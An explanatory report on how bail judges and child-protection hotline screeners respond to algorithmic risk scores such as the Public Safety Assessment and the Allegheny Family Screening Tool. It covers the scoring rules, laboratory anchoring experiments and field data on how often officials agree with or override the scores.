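# Do officials follow algorithmic risk scores? Field evidence from bail judges and child-protection screeners

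## What bail judges and hotline screeners are shown

A risk score is a number, computed from records, that ranks a person by the estimated chance of some later event. Public agencies in the United States give such scores to officials who must decide quickly about people they have never met. A bail judge, who decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail, may see a score for the chance that the person will miss court or face a new arrest. A child-protection hotline worker, who decides whether the agency investigates a report of abuse or neglect, may see a score for the chance that the child will later enter foster care.

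Dozens of jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system for bail that researchers completed in 2013 with money from the foundation now called Arnold Ventures. The best-known hotline score is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. Both leave the decision to the official, so a score can change what happens to a defendant or a child only by changing what the judge or hotline worker does.

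### The bail decision

After an arrest but before any conviction on the new charge, a judge or a lower judicial officer, such as a commissioner, decides whether the person goes free until the case ends, and on what terms. The terms may require only a promise to return to court, or they may include a deposit of money or regular check-ins with a supervision office.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how first bail hearings worked in Dane County, Wisconsin. A local rule called for the hearing within 48 hours of arrest. One commissioner heard roughly 20 to 40 people in an afternoon, for three to seven minutes each. The commissioner had usually read the charges and a sworn police account beforehand. At the hearing, a prosecutor spoke about the charges and the defendant's criminal record, and a public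 defender spoke about whatever helped the client, such as a job or family in the county. The defendant usually said nothing. The commissioner sometimes checked old cases on a computer.

The commissioner's main choice was between a signature bond and a cash bond. A person released on a signature bond pays nothing to leave jail but can owe a set amount if they miss court or break another condition, though the county rarely collected it. A cash bond keeps the person in jail until someone deposits the money. Wisconsin law limited cash bail to the amount needed to ensure the person returned to court, so commissioners thought more about whether the person would attend the next hearing than about new crimes.

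Judges in four Utah counties had less information. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a first decision that the judge makes online, from a file, with no hearing and no lawyers. The file holds the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, the results of any record search the judge chooses to run and, in some cases, the PSA.

Three later events count as failure: a missed court hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar, a new arrest before the case ends, and a new arrest for a violent offense. The second includes arrests by citation, where the police issue a summons instead of taking the person to jail. None of these events can happen while the person is in jail, so a judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have failed.

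### How the PSA turns a record into a recommendation

The PSA uses the person's age, current charge and criminal record, and needs no interview. It does not use jobs, housing or the strength of the evidence. The table gives the points, which come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that helps courts use the score.

| Input | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
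|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offense is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
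| Missed court dates, past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date, longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The tool then converts the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. For missed court dates, totals of 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7 points become scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, respectively. For new arrests, the corresponding totals are 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–13. The violence total becomes a yes-or-no flag, with 4 or more points counting as yes.

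For example, a 21-year-old man arrested for shoplifting might have another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and one missed court date last year. For missed court dates, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, and these 4 points give him a score of 4. For new arrests, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date, and these 7 points give him a score of 5. His violence total is 2, which is too low for the flag. A person with no record and no other charge pending can never get the flag, because they reach 3 points at most, however serious the current charge is.

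The recommendation to the judge comes from a separate grid that matches pairs of scores to release terms. Each jurisdiction writes its own. This is the grid in Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026), in force since March 2026. The entries are release levels, and the blanks are pairs of scores that the point system cannot produce.

| Missed-court score | New arrest 1 | New arrest 2 | New arrest 3 | New arrest 4 | New arrest 5 | New arrest 6 |
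|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| 3 | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | | | | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Level 1 means basic conditions and court reminders. Level 2 adds at least one check-in a month, and Level 3 at least two. The shoplifter, with scores of 4 and 5, falls in Level 2. Montana judges may depart from the grid because of the circumstances of the person or the case, such as a violent charge or a violence flag. When they do, they may also require money bail.

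The same man would have received a stricter recommendation under the older grid in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Decision Making Framework (DMF) Matrix (Arizona Sites)* (2015). That grid added his two scores, for a total of 9, and gave any total of 9 or higher its strictest label, maximum conditions if released. A judge who orders monthly check-ins for him therefore follows the recommendation in Montana but departs from it in Arizona. This difference alone makes compliance rates from different places hard to compare.

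The advice to courts has changed too. In 2017, Dane County's framework gave a recommendation on both bail and supervision. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Best Practices in Pretrial* (2021) told courts to replace such frameworks with a grid that recommends neither detention nor money bail. The grid is now understood to apply only after the judge has decided on release.

Judges receive a short report. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand and requires courts to report the three results separately, next to the person's result on each of the nine factors. The Utah report also listed the past events behind each factor, along with the recommendation. A judge who doubts a score can in principle see where it came from, but may not have time to look with five minutes per case.

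A high score is also a weaker prediction than it sounds. In Montana cases that closed between 2023 and 2025, 57 percent of people with a new-arrest score of 5 had no new arrest, and 70 percent of those with a missed-court score of 4 had no warrant for a missed hearing. Even at 6, the top of the new-arrest scale, 46 percent had no new arrest.

### The hotline decision

A call about a child in Allegheny County may come from a teacher, doctor, neighbor or relative, either through Pennsylvania's state hotline or directly to the county. If the allegation is legally classified as abuse or severe neglect, the county must begin an investigation within 24 hours, and hotline staff have no say in the decision. About 17 percent of reports in 2015 fell under that rule. A score can matter only for the rest, which are mostly allegations of less severe neglect and family trouble.

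For these reports, the hotline worker, or screener, decides with a supervisor whether to screen the report in, which means an investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. In some cases a worker first visits the family, for example when the allegation affects a child of three or younger. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), a collection of documents on the AFST's design and evaluation, counts 116,436 such reports between April 2010 and May 2016. The county screened out 52 percent of them.

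Screeners record their own opinion before they see the score, which matters for judging its influence. The screener takes down the allegation, gathers more information from the caller and county records, and enters his or her own ratings of risk and safety. The screener runs the AFST only after entering these ratings, and then talks with the supervisor before a decision is made. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot influence what they find in the home.

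Even before 2016, screeners could look up jail records, welfare receipt and mental-health services. But there was a lot to read, since a single report might involve half a dozen people with long files, and the county could not ensure that two screeners gave the same fact the same weight. A father's recent arrest might count heavily against one family and go unread in another family's file.

### How the first AFST made its number

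The designers, a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, wanted to predict harm to children. The records didn't measure harm reliably, because the county had already intervened in many of these families. The team therefore chose two proxies and built a statistical model for each. The removal model estimates the chance that a child enters foster care within two years if the county investigates. The new-report model estimates the chance that someone reports the child again within two years if the county does not investigate. The team kept 112 of more than 800 candidate variables.

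Neither model's predictions are close to certain. In tests on held-back data, the removal model, without race as an input, ranked a child who later went into foster care above one who did not about 76 times in 100. The equivalent figure for the new-report model, on the outcome it predicts, was about 72. Random ranking would give 50.

Screeners see a score from 1 to 20 rather than a percentage. The county ranks children by their estimated chance of removal and divides the ranking into twentieths, so a score of 20 means the riskiest 5 percent and a score of 1 the safest 5 percent. Because the score shows only rank, a 20 does not mean that removal is nearly certain, or twice as likely as at 10.

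Each child on a report gets both scores, and the screener sees the highest of them all. Writing R for a child's removal score and N for the new-report score:

shown score = the largest R or N of any child on the report

mandatory flag = on, if any child's R is 18 or more

A child who scores 15 on one model and 17 on the other therefore produces a 17 on the screen. A few cases with a single child show some odd consequences of this rule.

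| Removal score | New-report score | Number on screen | Mandatory flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 17 | 17 | no |
| 17 | 15 | 17 | no |
| 12 | 20 | 20 | no |
| 18 | 9 | 18 | yes |

A screener who sees only a score of 17 cannot tell whether it reflects the risk of foster care or of another call to the hotline. A report with a score of 18 may also carry a flag when one with a score of 20 does not. Taking the maximum raises scores, especially for large families. From 2010 to 2016, the highest score per report averaged between 13.0 and 13.5, compared with the 10.5 expected if every score from 1 to 20 were equally common.

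Despite its name, the "mandatory screen-in" flag can be overridden. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that screening out a flagged report requires a supervisor's approval. Investigating a family with a low score required no such approval, so the first AFST made it harder to override a flag than to investigate a low-scoring family. When the designers ran the model on past reports, 22 percent of the children in the flagged group entered foster care within two years, compared with 2 percent in the group labeled low. The county did not remove the other 78 percent of flagged children in that time.

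Screeners had three hours of training before the launch. Trainers told them that the score reflects only the family's history, not the current allegation. The strongest reason to keep a person in the process is that the screener has heard the caller's account, which the score doesn't reflect.

### What changed later

The county replaced the first version in December 2018. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains that later versions no longer predict new reports, only removal from the home, because a high chance of another report could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

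The rules around the score had also expanded by April 2024. A report with a score of 18 to 20 and at least one child under 16 fell under a high-risk protocol. The screener saw that label instead of the number, and the software set the decision to "screen in" by default. A low-risk protocol covered scores of 1 to 12 where every child was at least seven, and its default was to screen out. Supervisors could change either default and, by the county's account, regularly did. It is unconfirmed whether these rules still held in 2026. Findings from 2016 to 2018 concern screeners who saw a number, with a flag on some reports. Later findings partly concern screeners who saw a decision already filled in by the software, which may affect them quite differently.

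### Following a score, and being pulled by it

Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County bail hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanor cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond, and the defense wanted a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call", ordered the signature bond and said he would go along with the PSA.

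The decision matched the recommendation, so it counts as agreement. Had he ordered the $300, it would have been an override. Influence is the change in decisions caused by showing the score. His words suggest that the PSA swayed him, but he might have ordered the same bond without it, and this hearing alone can't show whether he would have. Measuring influence requires comparing many similar cases with and without the score. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison from the same county. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, commissioners gave signature bonds to 45 percent when they had the PSA and to 58 percent when they did not, an influence of 13 percentage points.

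Officials' decisions can often match a tool's recommendations even when the tool has no influence on them. According to a county count that Greiner and colleagues cite, 72 percent of Dane County arrestees between 2012 and 2016 received only signature bonds. A tool that recommended signature bonds for 72 percent of arrestees, picked at random, would match the commissioners' decisions about 60 percent of the time (0.72 × 0.72 plus 0.28 × 0.28), even if nobody read its recommendations.

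The printout's influence may be healthy or not. A commissioner who changes his mind after learning from it about a missed court date has used information. Anchoring is the pull of a judgment toward a number seen beforehand, and it can occur even when the number carries no information. Automation bias is following a system's output despite available information that it is wrong, as when the prosecutor mentions an out-of-state conviction missing from the printout and the commissioner still goes by the low score. Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect. A commissioner who once released a man with a low score and saw him back within the week may discount later low scores, including sound ones.

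The same terms apply to the hotline. Suppose a caller reports a filthy apartment. The parents have long histories with the county, the removal score is 18, and the flag appears. The screener phones the school, hears nothing worrying and wants to close the report. Sending it to investigation would be agreement, and closing it with the supervisor's approval would be an override. If the screener thought the family a moderate risk before seeing the 18 and a grave risk afterward, having learned nothing else about it, that looks like anchoring. A screener who investigates only because of a mistaken flag commits what De-Arteaga and colleagues call an error of commission, while closing a troubling report because the score was low would be an error of omission. A screener who dismisses the 18 because they have seen several high-scoring families turn out to be fine shows algorithm aversion.

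The 18 could itself have been a mistake. For a time, a computing fault in Allegheny County fed wrong inputs into the model, so the score on the screen (the shown score) sometimes differed from the score that correct inputs would have produced (the assessed score). If the assessed score was 11, closing the report was a corrective override, even though the screener could not have known about the fault.

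A wrong score is easy to define in that example because someone can recompute it, but much harder to define when the arithmetic is right. Most people in Montana with a score of 5 stay free of arrest, so a defendant with a 5 who comes to court and stays out of trouble doesn't prove the score wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast diagnosis, where there is a fact to find at the time of the decision, with forecasts of behavior, which leave some uncertainty that no person or model can remove. Officials may also depart from a score they believe. A Wisconsin commissioner can accept that a man is likely to be arrested again and still have no legal ground for a high cash bond, and a screener may know that a colleague investigated the same family last month.

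There are two separate questions about officials who see a risk score: whether it moves their decisions toward it, and whether they can tell when it is wrong.

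## What laboratory experiments predict

Psychologists have studied how seeing a number influences people's judgments since the 1970s, and from about 2018 several teams tested this effect with risk scores. Most of their participants were members of the public rather than officials. They worked alone at a screen for a few dollars and judged defendants they would never meet.

### The anchoring index

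Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who first described anchoring in 1974, had people spin a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who spun a 10 guessed 25 percent on average, and those who spun a 65 guessed 45 percent, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

The anchoring index expresses the pull as a share of the distance between the two anchors:

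anchoring index = (mean answer after high anchor − mean answer after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means people ignored the number, and an index of 1 means their answers moved as far as the number did.

Anchoring affects experts too. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale sent real estate agents to value a house and gave them a booklet listing either a low or a high asking price. The anchoring index was 0.41 for the agents and 0.48 for business students doing the same task. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. The average sentence was five months after a low roll and eight months after a high one.

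Unlike dice in the case of a shoplifter, a risk score carries some information about the defendant, so people who move toward the score may be learning from it as well as anchoring on it. Experimenters can separate the two effects by falsifying the score.

### Scores with three points added or taken away

In an online experiment published in 2019, researchers altered the COMPAS scores they showed to participants. COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. The experiment used 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants read a short profile with the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and number of earlier convictions, and then gave their own risk score. One group saw the true COMPAS score minus three points, with a floor of 0, and the other saw it plus three, with a ceiling of 10. A defendant with a true score of 5 therefore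 appeared as a 2 to one group and an 8 to the other.

The low group gave an average score of 3.88 and the high group 5.96. The researchers reported an average anchoring index of 0.57, which looks high. The two means differ by 2.08 points, so the index is only 0.35 where the displayed scores were six points apart. The floor and ceiling of the scale narrowed that gap for some defendants, which raises the index. But for these means to give an index of 0.57, the average gap would have to be below four points, and only true scores of 1, 9 or 10 produce a gap of four points or less. It is safer to conclude that people moved between a third and a little over half of the distance between the displayed scores.

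In either case they followed a number that was wrong by up to three points, with the defendant's record in front of them.

The same team had earlier shown true scores to some participants and no scores to others, with 75 people in each group. Predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend were correct 54 percent of the time without scores and 51 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65 percent of the time. A third group saw the scores with a warning about possible racial bias, modeled on one the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires, and was no more or less accurate. These results are hard to reconcile with scores strongly influencing people's estimates, since people who move halfway toward a better forecaster should become more accurate. Perhaps the scores shifted their estimates without often changing their yes-or-no predictions.

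In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) also had laypeople predict new arrests from short descriptions, but concluded that they did not anchor on the tool's predictions. Participants spent less than ten seconds on most cases, which is a reason to be cautious about online experiments in general, including those that do find anchoring.

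### How much weight people give a sound score

The largest body of work comes from Ben Green and Yiling Chen, then both at Harvard. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), 554 online participants each judged 25 defendants, estimating the chance that each one would miss court or be arrested again if released. The defendants were real people whose outcomes the researchers knew. All participants saw the same kind of profile, and a randomly chosen group also saw a risk estimate from a statistical model about as accurate as the scores courts use.

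This design has only one anchor per defendant, so its measure differs slightly from the anchoring index. It is how far the average estimate moves toward the score when people see it, as a share of the gap between the score and the average unaided estimate. Suppose people estimate a man's risk at 30 percent on average without the score and 42 percent with it, and the score is 50 percent. The estimate has moved 12 of the 20 points toward the score, or 0.6. The average across defendants was 0.61, excluding 112 for whom the score and the unaided estimate were nearly the same. So participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgment.

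Participants would have predicted more accurately if they had given the score more weight. Green and Chen graded each estimate from 0 to 1 by how close it came to what happened. A 30 percent risk estimate, for example, earns 0.91 if the person stays out of trouble and 0.51 if not. People who did not see the score averaged 0.756, people who saw it averaged 0.786, and the score alone averaged 0.807. Fewer than a quarter of the people who saw the score predicted more accurately than the score alone.

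The movement toward the score was therefore mostly an improvement. Together with the results from the altered COMPAS scores, this suggests that people give a computed number a fairly steady weight of around a half, even when more or less weight is warranted. But the weight varied with the defendant's race. When the score was higher than their unaided estimate, people moved 0.68 of the way toward it for Black defendants and 0.54 of the way for white defendants.

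### Estimates move more than decisions

Bail judges choose whether to release or hold people rather than submit a percentage, and a change in their estimate of risk may not change that choice. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* with 2,140 online participants. About half considered bail cases and half considered government loans for home improvements. Within each half, some people saw a score and others did not, and some estimated risk while others made the decision. The researchers separated the two tasks because asking people to estimate risk first would lead them to give it more weight in their decision.

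In the bail cases, seeing the score lowered the average chance of detention only from 44.5 to 42.1 percent, because it moved decisions in opposite directions. It cut the chance of detention by 6.3 points for a defendant whom participants saw as a 30 percent risk, and raised it by 8.7 points for one they saw as a 60 percent risk. Green and Chen conclude that a score changes how much weight people give to risk, as well as how high they think the risk is. Participants did not seem to notice the change in weight, since those who had seen a score said afterward that they were less in favor of basing decisions on risk.

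Part of this result may come from the study's design. Green and Chen could not observe what each decision-maker thought the risk was, so they used the average estimate from the people who gave estimates. If decision-makers' own estimates vary more when they see no score, the average describes each of them less well, and their decisions will appear to depend less on risk than they do.

The loan cases are harder to explain away. The score lowered people's average estimate of the chance of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, but the share of applications they rejected hardly changed (22.1 percent without the score and 23.1 percent with it). The loan decisions alone would suggest that participants ignored the score.

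Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi gave participants machine advice about whether defendants would reoffend. Participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases, according to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*. How much influence such advice appears to have in laboratory experiments depends a good deal on whether people answer on a scale or with a yes or no.

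### Telling a good score from a bad one

An official who follows a score most of the time can still be a useful check on it, provided they depart from it when it is wrong. In the 2019 experiment, the participants who saw the score also rated its accuracy at the end. Each had seen a different set of 25 defendants, so the score had been more accurate for some participants than for others, but their ratings were unrelated to how accurate it had been. Across both groups, the people most confident in their own estimates tended to make the worst ones.

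In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested whether a better display would help. They tried five ways of showing the score to 1,888 participants, who judged either defendants or loan applicants, alongside a group that saw no score. The table shows whether people followed a score more or less closely when it turned out to be more accurate. An official who is good at catching errors would produce the result "closer when accurate".

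| What participants saw | Defendants | Loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| The score | Less closely when accurate | No relation |
| The score, already filled in as their answer | No relation | No relation |
| The score, after giving an estimate of their own | No relation | No relation |
| The score and the facts behind it | Less closely when accurate | Closer when accurate |
| The score, then the real outcome of each case | Less closely when accurate | No relation |

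Only one of the ten combinations gave the hoped-for result. Two of the displays resemble procedures in Allegheny County, where screeners rate a family before they see the AFST score and where, under the later protocols, the software filled in a default decision. Neither display helped people tell good scores from bad ones. Asking people for their own estimate first did produce the most accurate final answers. Their predictions about defendants earned an average grade of 0.782, compared with 0.774 for people who simply saw the score.

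The test was hard, however, because participants had little information that could reveal a mistake. They saw the facts the model had already used, plus race and sex for defendants. Accuracy here also depends on a single outcome, which cannot by itself prove a score wrong. A screener who has heard from the caller that a violent relative moved in last week has much more information for judging the score. The experiments show that people do not detect errors when nothing they see points to one, but they provide much less evidence about how people respond when something does.

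### Experiments with judges

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which judges showed anchoring when they read short fictional cases. The anchors in this research include sentencing demands and caps on damages, but not computed risk. There is also evidence from real courtrooms in Maryland, where errors in sentencing calculations acted as accidental anchors.

Green and Chen summarize two experiments that showed risk assessments to law students or judges. In the smaller one, 83 law students sentenced fictional defendants. Seeing an assessment raised the sentence for a high-risk defendant and lowered it for a low-risk one, as expected if people simply adjust their decisions toward the score. In the other, which Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan ran with 340 judges, the assessment made judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate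 a well-off one.

So the judges did respond to the assessment, but anchoring alone would not produce that split. They seem to have interpreted similar information differently depending on whom it was about. Neither experiment gave participants an altered score, so neither can show whether lawyers or judges would follow a wrong score or notice the error.

Green and Chen argue that their results with laypeople should carry over in part, because judges and financial professionals have shown many of the same biases in other experiments. But they also cite work in which experts used algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople did. An experienced judge may give her own view more weight than an online worker would, and so move less toward a risk score, whether or not the score is sound.

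### Four predictions for the field

If officials behave as the participants did, four things should be visible in real decisions.

1. Decisions move toward the score. Officials who see a high score should detain or investigate more often than they would in similar cases without it, and those who see a low score less often. The overall rate may barely change, because the two movements can cancel out.

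2. They do so even when the score is wrong. Take a screener who would have placed a family at 10 on the 20-point scale, and who sees an 18 because of a computing fault. With the weight that Green and Chen measured, the family would end up near 15 in the screener's mind.

3. Professionals are not exempt. Training and experience may reduce the pull, as they seem to have done slightly for the real estate agents, but should not remove it.

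4. People cannot tell which scores to reject. Overrides should be about as common when the score is sound as when it is mistaken, and officials who override should do no better than the score would have done.

The first prediction has the most support, though more for estimates than for decisions. The second rests mainly on the altered COMPAS scores. The third is based on studies of other kinds of anchor, and the fourth on people who had little chance of succeeding. The second could hold even if the fourth fails, because a screener could be drawn partway toward a faulty score of 18 and still override it more often than a correct one.

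### What is different in an office

The most obvious difference between the experiments and real decisions is the stakes. Green and Chen's participants could earn a bonus of a dollar or two for good estimates, and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used money to imitate high stakes. Paying people to be right, or to avoid one particular kind of error, did not make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did. An office that makes it harder to depart from the score, as Allegheny County does with its mandatory flag, may therefore get more agreement without more careful thought.

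Officials also have more information than laboratory participants did. The laboratory profile held a handful of facts, all relevant to risk, and participants in the 2021 experiment spent well under 40 seconds on each profile. A commissioner has read a police account and hears two lawyers argue. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this extra material contains both useful facts the algorithm lacks and distractions, such as a defendant's demeanor, so it can lead to good or bad overrides. It also contains anchors that compete with the score, such as a prosecutor's request for a $300 cash bond, which may reduce the score's influence.

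Participants in these experiments did not have to discuss cases with anyone. A screener must discuss the report with a supervisor, who may question a decision based only on the risk score, or may have seen the same score and been influenced in the same direction.

Unlike online workers, judges can also be publicly blamed for their decisions, which gives them a reason unrelated to anchoring to follow high scores and override low ones. If a judge releases a man with a high score and he is arrested for a shooting, she can expect newspapers to report it. If she detains a man with a low score, no one will learn that he would have come to court.

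Repeated use could make officials follow scores more or less closely. When participants in *The Principles and Limits* learned the real outcome after each defendant, the share of answers that matched the score exactly fell from 43 percent on the first case to an average of 26 percent on the rest. Many began to guess 0 or 100 percent, as if the score had failed because it wasn't certain, and their accuracy dropped to that of people who had no score. Officials get much slower feedback, but they remember the cases that went wrong. Over time, they may also learn which scores deserve a second look. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range, one of several working habits that could weaken the scores' influence.

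People can also learn to predict a model's scores. The participants who gave their own estimate before seeing the score made better first estimates than people who never saw scores, apparently because they had learned from earlier cases how the model scored. A screener who has seen thousands of AFST scores may likewise anticipate the next one. Her first rating would then already reflect some of the score's influence, and comparing it with her final decision would understate that influence.

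## Counting how often officials depart from the score

The simplest way to study officials who use a risk score is to count how often their decisions match the recommendation. An agency can do this from its own records, but a score may have less influence in a court with high agreement than in one with low agreement.

A court that overrides a risk score more often may still be influenced by it more, because judges would have made some of the recommended decisions without it. Suppose two courts adopt the same bail score. Over the next 1,000 cases in each court, judges agree with the recommendation 820 times in Court A and 600 times in Court B. In 1,000 similar cases that each court decided before it had the score, judges' decisions matched what the score would have recommended 800 times in Court A and 450 times in Court B. If nothing else changed in the meantime, the score raised agreement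 by 2 percentage points in Court A and 15 in Court B.

Even these are net figures. In Court A, the score might have moved 50 decisions into line with the recommendation and, because some judges distrust the score, moved 30 out of line.

Low agreement doesn't guarantee high influence either. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law made release without money bail the default for defendants whom a risk tool rated low or moderate. The median judge granted such release to only 37 percent of them. The share of this group who got out of jail before trial, including those who paid bail, rose from 63 to 67 percent when the law took effect. That is an influence of at most 4 percentage points, compared with the 37 that full compliance would have added. In Virginia, where another tool recommends lighter sentences for low-risk offenders, the median judge followed the recommendation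 about 40 percent of the time. The share of eligible offenders who got such sentences was 34 percent before the state adopted the tool and 33 percent afterward.

### One set of records, several agreement rates

The Virginia tool is a sentencing worksheet for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses for whom the state's guidelines recommend prison or jail. A probation officer or prosecutor typically fills it in, assigning points for factors such as age, gender and criminal record. The tool recommends an alternative sentence for people who score below a cut-off and leaves the guidelines' recommendation unchanged for the rest. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2018) tallies the sentences judges gave the 8,443 people eligible in fiscal year 2016.

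| Worksheet result | People | Got an alternative sentence | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 3,396 | 1,433 (42%) | 1,963 (58%) |
| Higher risk | 4,020 | 941 (23%) | 3,079 (77%) |
| No worksheet on file | 1,027 | 408 (40%) | 619 (60%) |

Judges' decisions matched the worksheet for 42 percent of people with a low-risk result, 77 percent of people with a higher-risk result and 61 percent of the two groups together. The combined rate doesn't show that judges were more severe than the worksheet 1,963 times and more lenient 941 times. Virginia's legislature wanted the tool to keep low-risk people out of prison, so the 42 percent matters most for its purposes. The 61 percent also overstates how closely judges followed the worksheet, because about 52 percent of their decisions would have matched it even if they had handed out the same number of alternative sentences without regard to it.

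At least part of the gap between 42 and 23 percent may come from differences in criminal record rather than from the worksheet. People with a low-risk result tend to have shorter records, and judges can see those records for themselves. People with no worksheet on file got alternative sentences almost as often as the low-risk group, but they aren't a fair comparison. Their cases more often included a written plea agreement (62 percent, against 39 percent of other cases), and the lawyers may have discussed risk while negotiating it.

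The rate also depends on what counts as following the recommendation. Of the 1,433 low-risk people who got an alternative sentence, 680 went to a local jail instead of a state prison. If jail is not counted as an alternative, agreement falls from 42 to 22 percent.

### When the official has little choice

Garrett and Monahan also sent a survey to all 161 of the state's circuit judges, and 85 replied. About half said they always or almost always consider the worksheet, and roughly another third said they usually do. One skeptic reported paying the worksheets very little attention and likened using them to going to a psychic.

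Most of these judges say they use the tool, yet Virginia judges follow its low-risk recommendation less than half the time. A shortage of alternatives, such as outpatient drug treatment, may partly explain this. Seven in ten judges rated the supply as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that a larger supply would change their sentences. One described a 13-week wait for a first mental-health interview. Override counts therefore include judges who trust the worksheet but have no program to offer, as well as judges who distrust it.

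Limited capacity affects hotlines in the same way. If 400 of 1,000 reports score high enough to be recommended for investigation but the agency has investigators for only 300, screeners must override the score at least 100 times. Hiring more investigators would then raise the agreement rate even if screeners' opinion of the score stayed the same.

Cases that leave no discretion can distort the count in the other direction. Suppose the law requires an investigation in 170 of those 1,000 reports, and the score also recommends one in each. Screeners decide the remaining 830 and agree with the score in 498 of them, or 60 percent. If the agency counts all 1,000 reports, the agreement rate rises to 67 percent because it includes the investigations that the law required.

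### Published rates from bail courts

Published figures on bail decisions vary widely, partly because they count different things. Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues studied a large southeastern county that used the PSA in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (2024). Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) gives rates for New York City's own tool, which predicts only whether people will return to court. Garrett and Monahan cite both a newspaper's account of a review in Chicago and a federal court's findings about Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston.

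| Place | Recommendations counted | Decisions that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Southeastern county, 2017–2018 | All, for 8,486 people | 53% |
| New York City, nonviolent felonies, 2021–2023 | Release without bail or conditions | About half |
| New York City, violent felonies, 2021–2023 | Release without bail or conditions | Less than a third |
| Chicago, reported in 2016 | All, in more than 1,500 cases | 15% |
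| Harris County, before its 2019 reform | Release | As few as 34% |

Of the figures here, only the southeastern county's 53 percent certainly concerns the PSA, and it measures how often judges agreed with pretrial officers, not with the score. The county's grid has no entry for detention, but the officers could recommend it anyway. They did so for 78 percent of people, including most of those with the lowest missed-court and new-arrest scores. When a judge released a low-scoring person against an officer's advice, the decision was recorded as an override, although the score may well have supported release.

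Of the 3,987 overrides in that county, 91 percent went toward release. Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in a large southeastern county that used a different tool. According to Bechtel and colleagues' summary, judges there matched the recommendation in less than half of cases and often departed toward harsher terms, including money bail. Two courts can therefore both follow the recommendations about half the time, even though one jails fewer people than its tool recommends and the other is stricter than its tool. Overrides are even more one-sided in Ontario's correctional system, where staff can change the risk level that a score assigns. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* reports that staff changed the level in 15.4 percent of cases and that 94.1 percent of these changes raised it.

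A tool's mix of recommendations limits how officials can override it. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that the tool recommended release without conditions in 88 percent of 251,917 arraignments. Nearly all overrides there must therefore be harsher than the recommendation, and a judge who never read the assessment and released everyone without conditions would agree with it 88 percent of the time.

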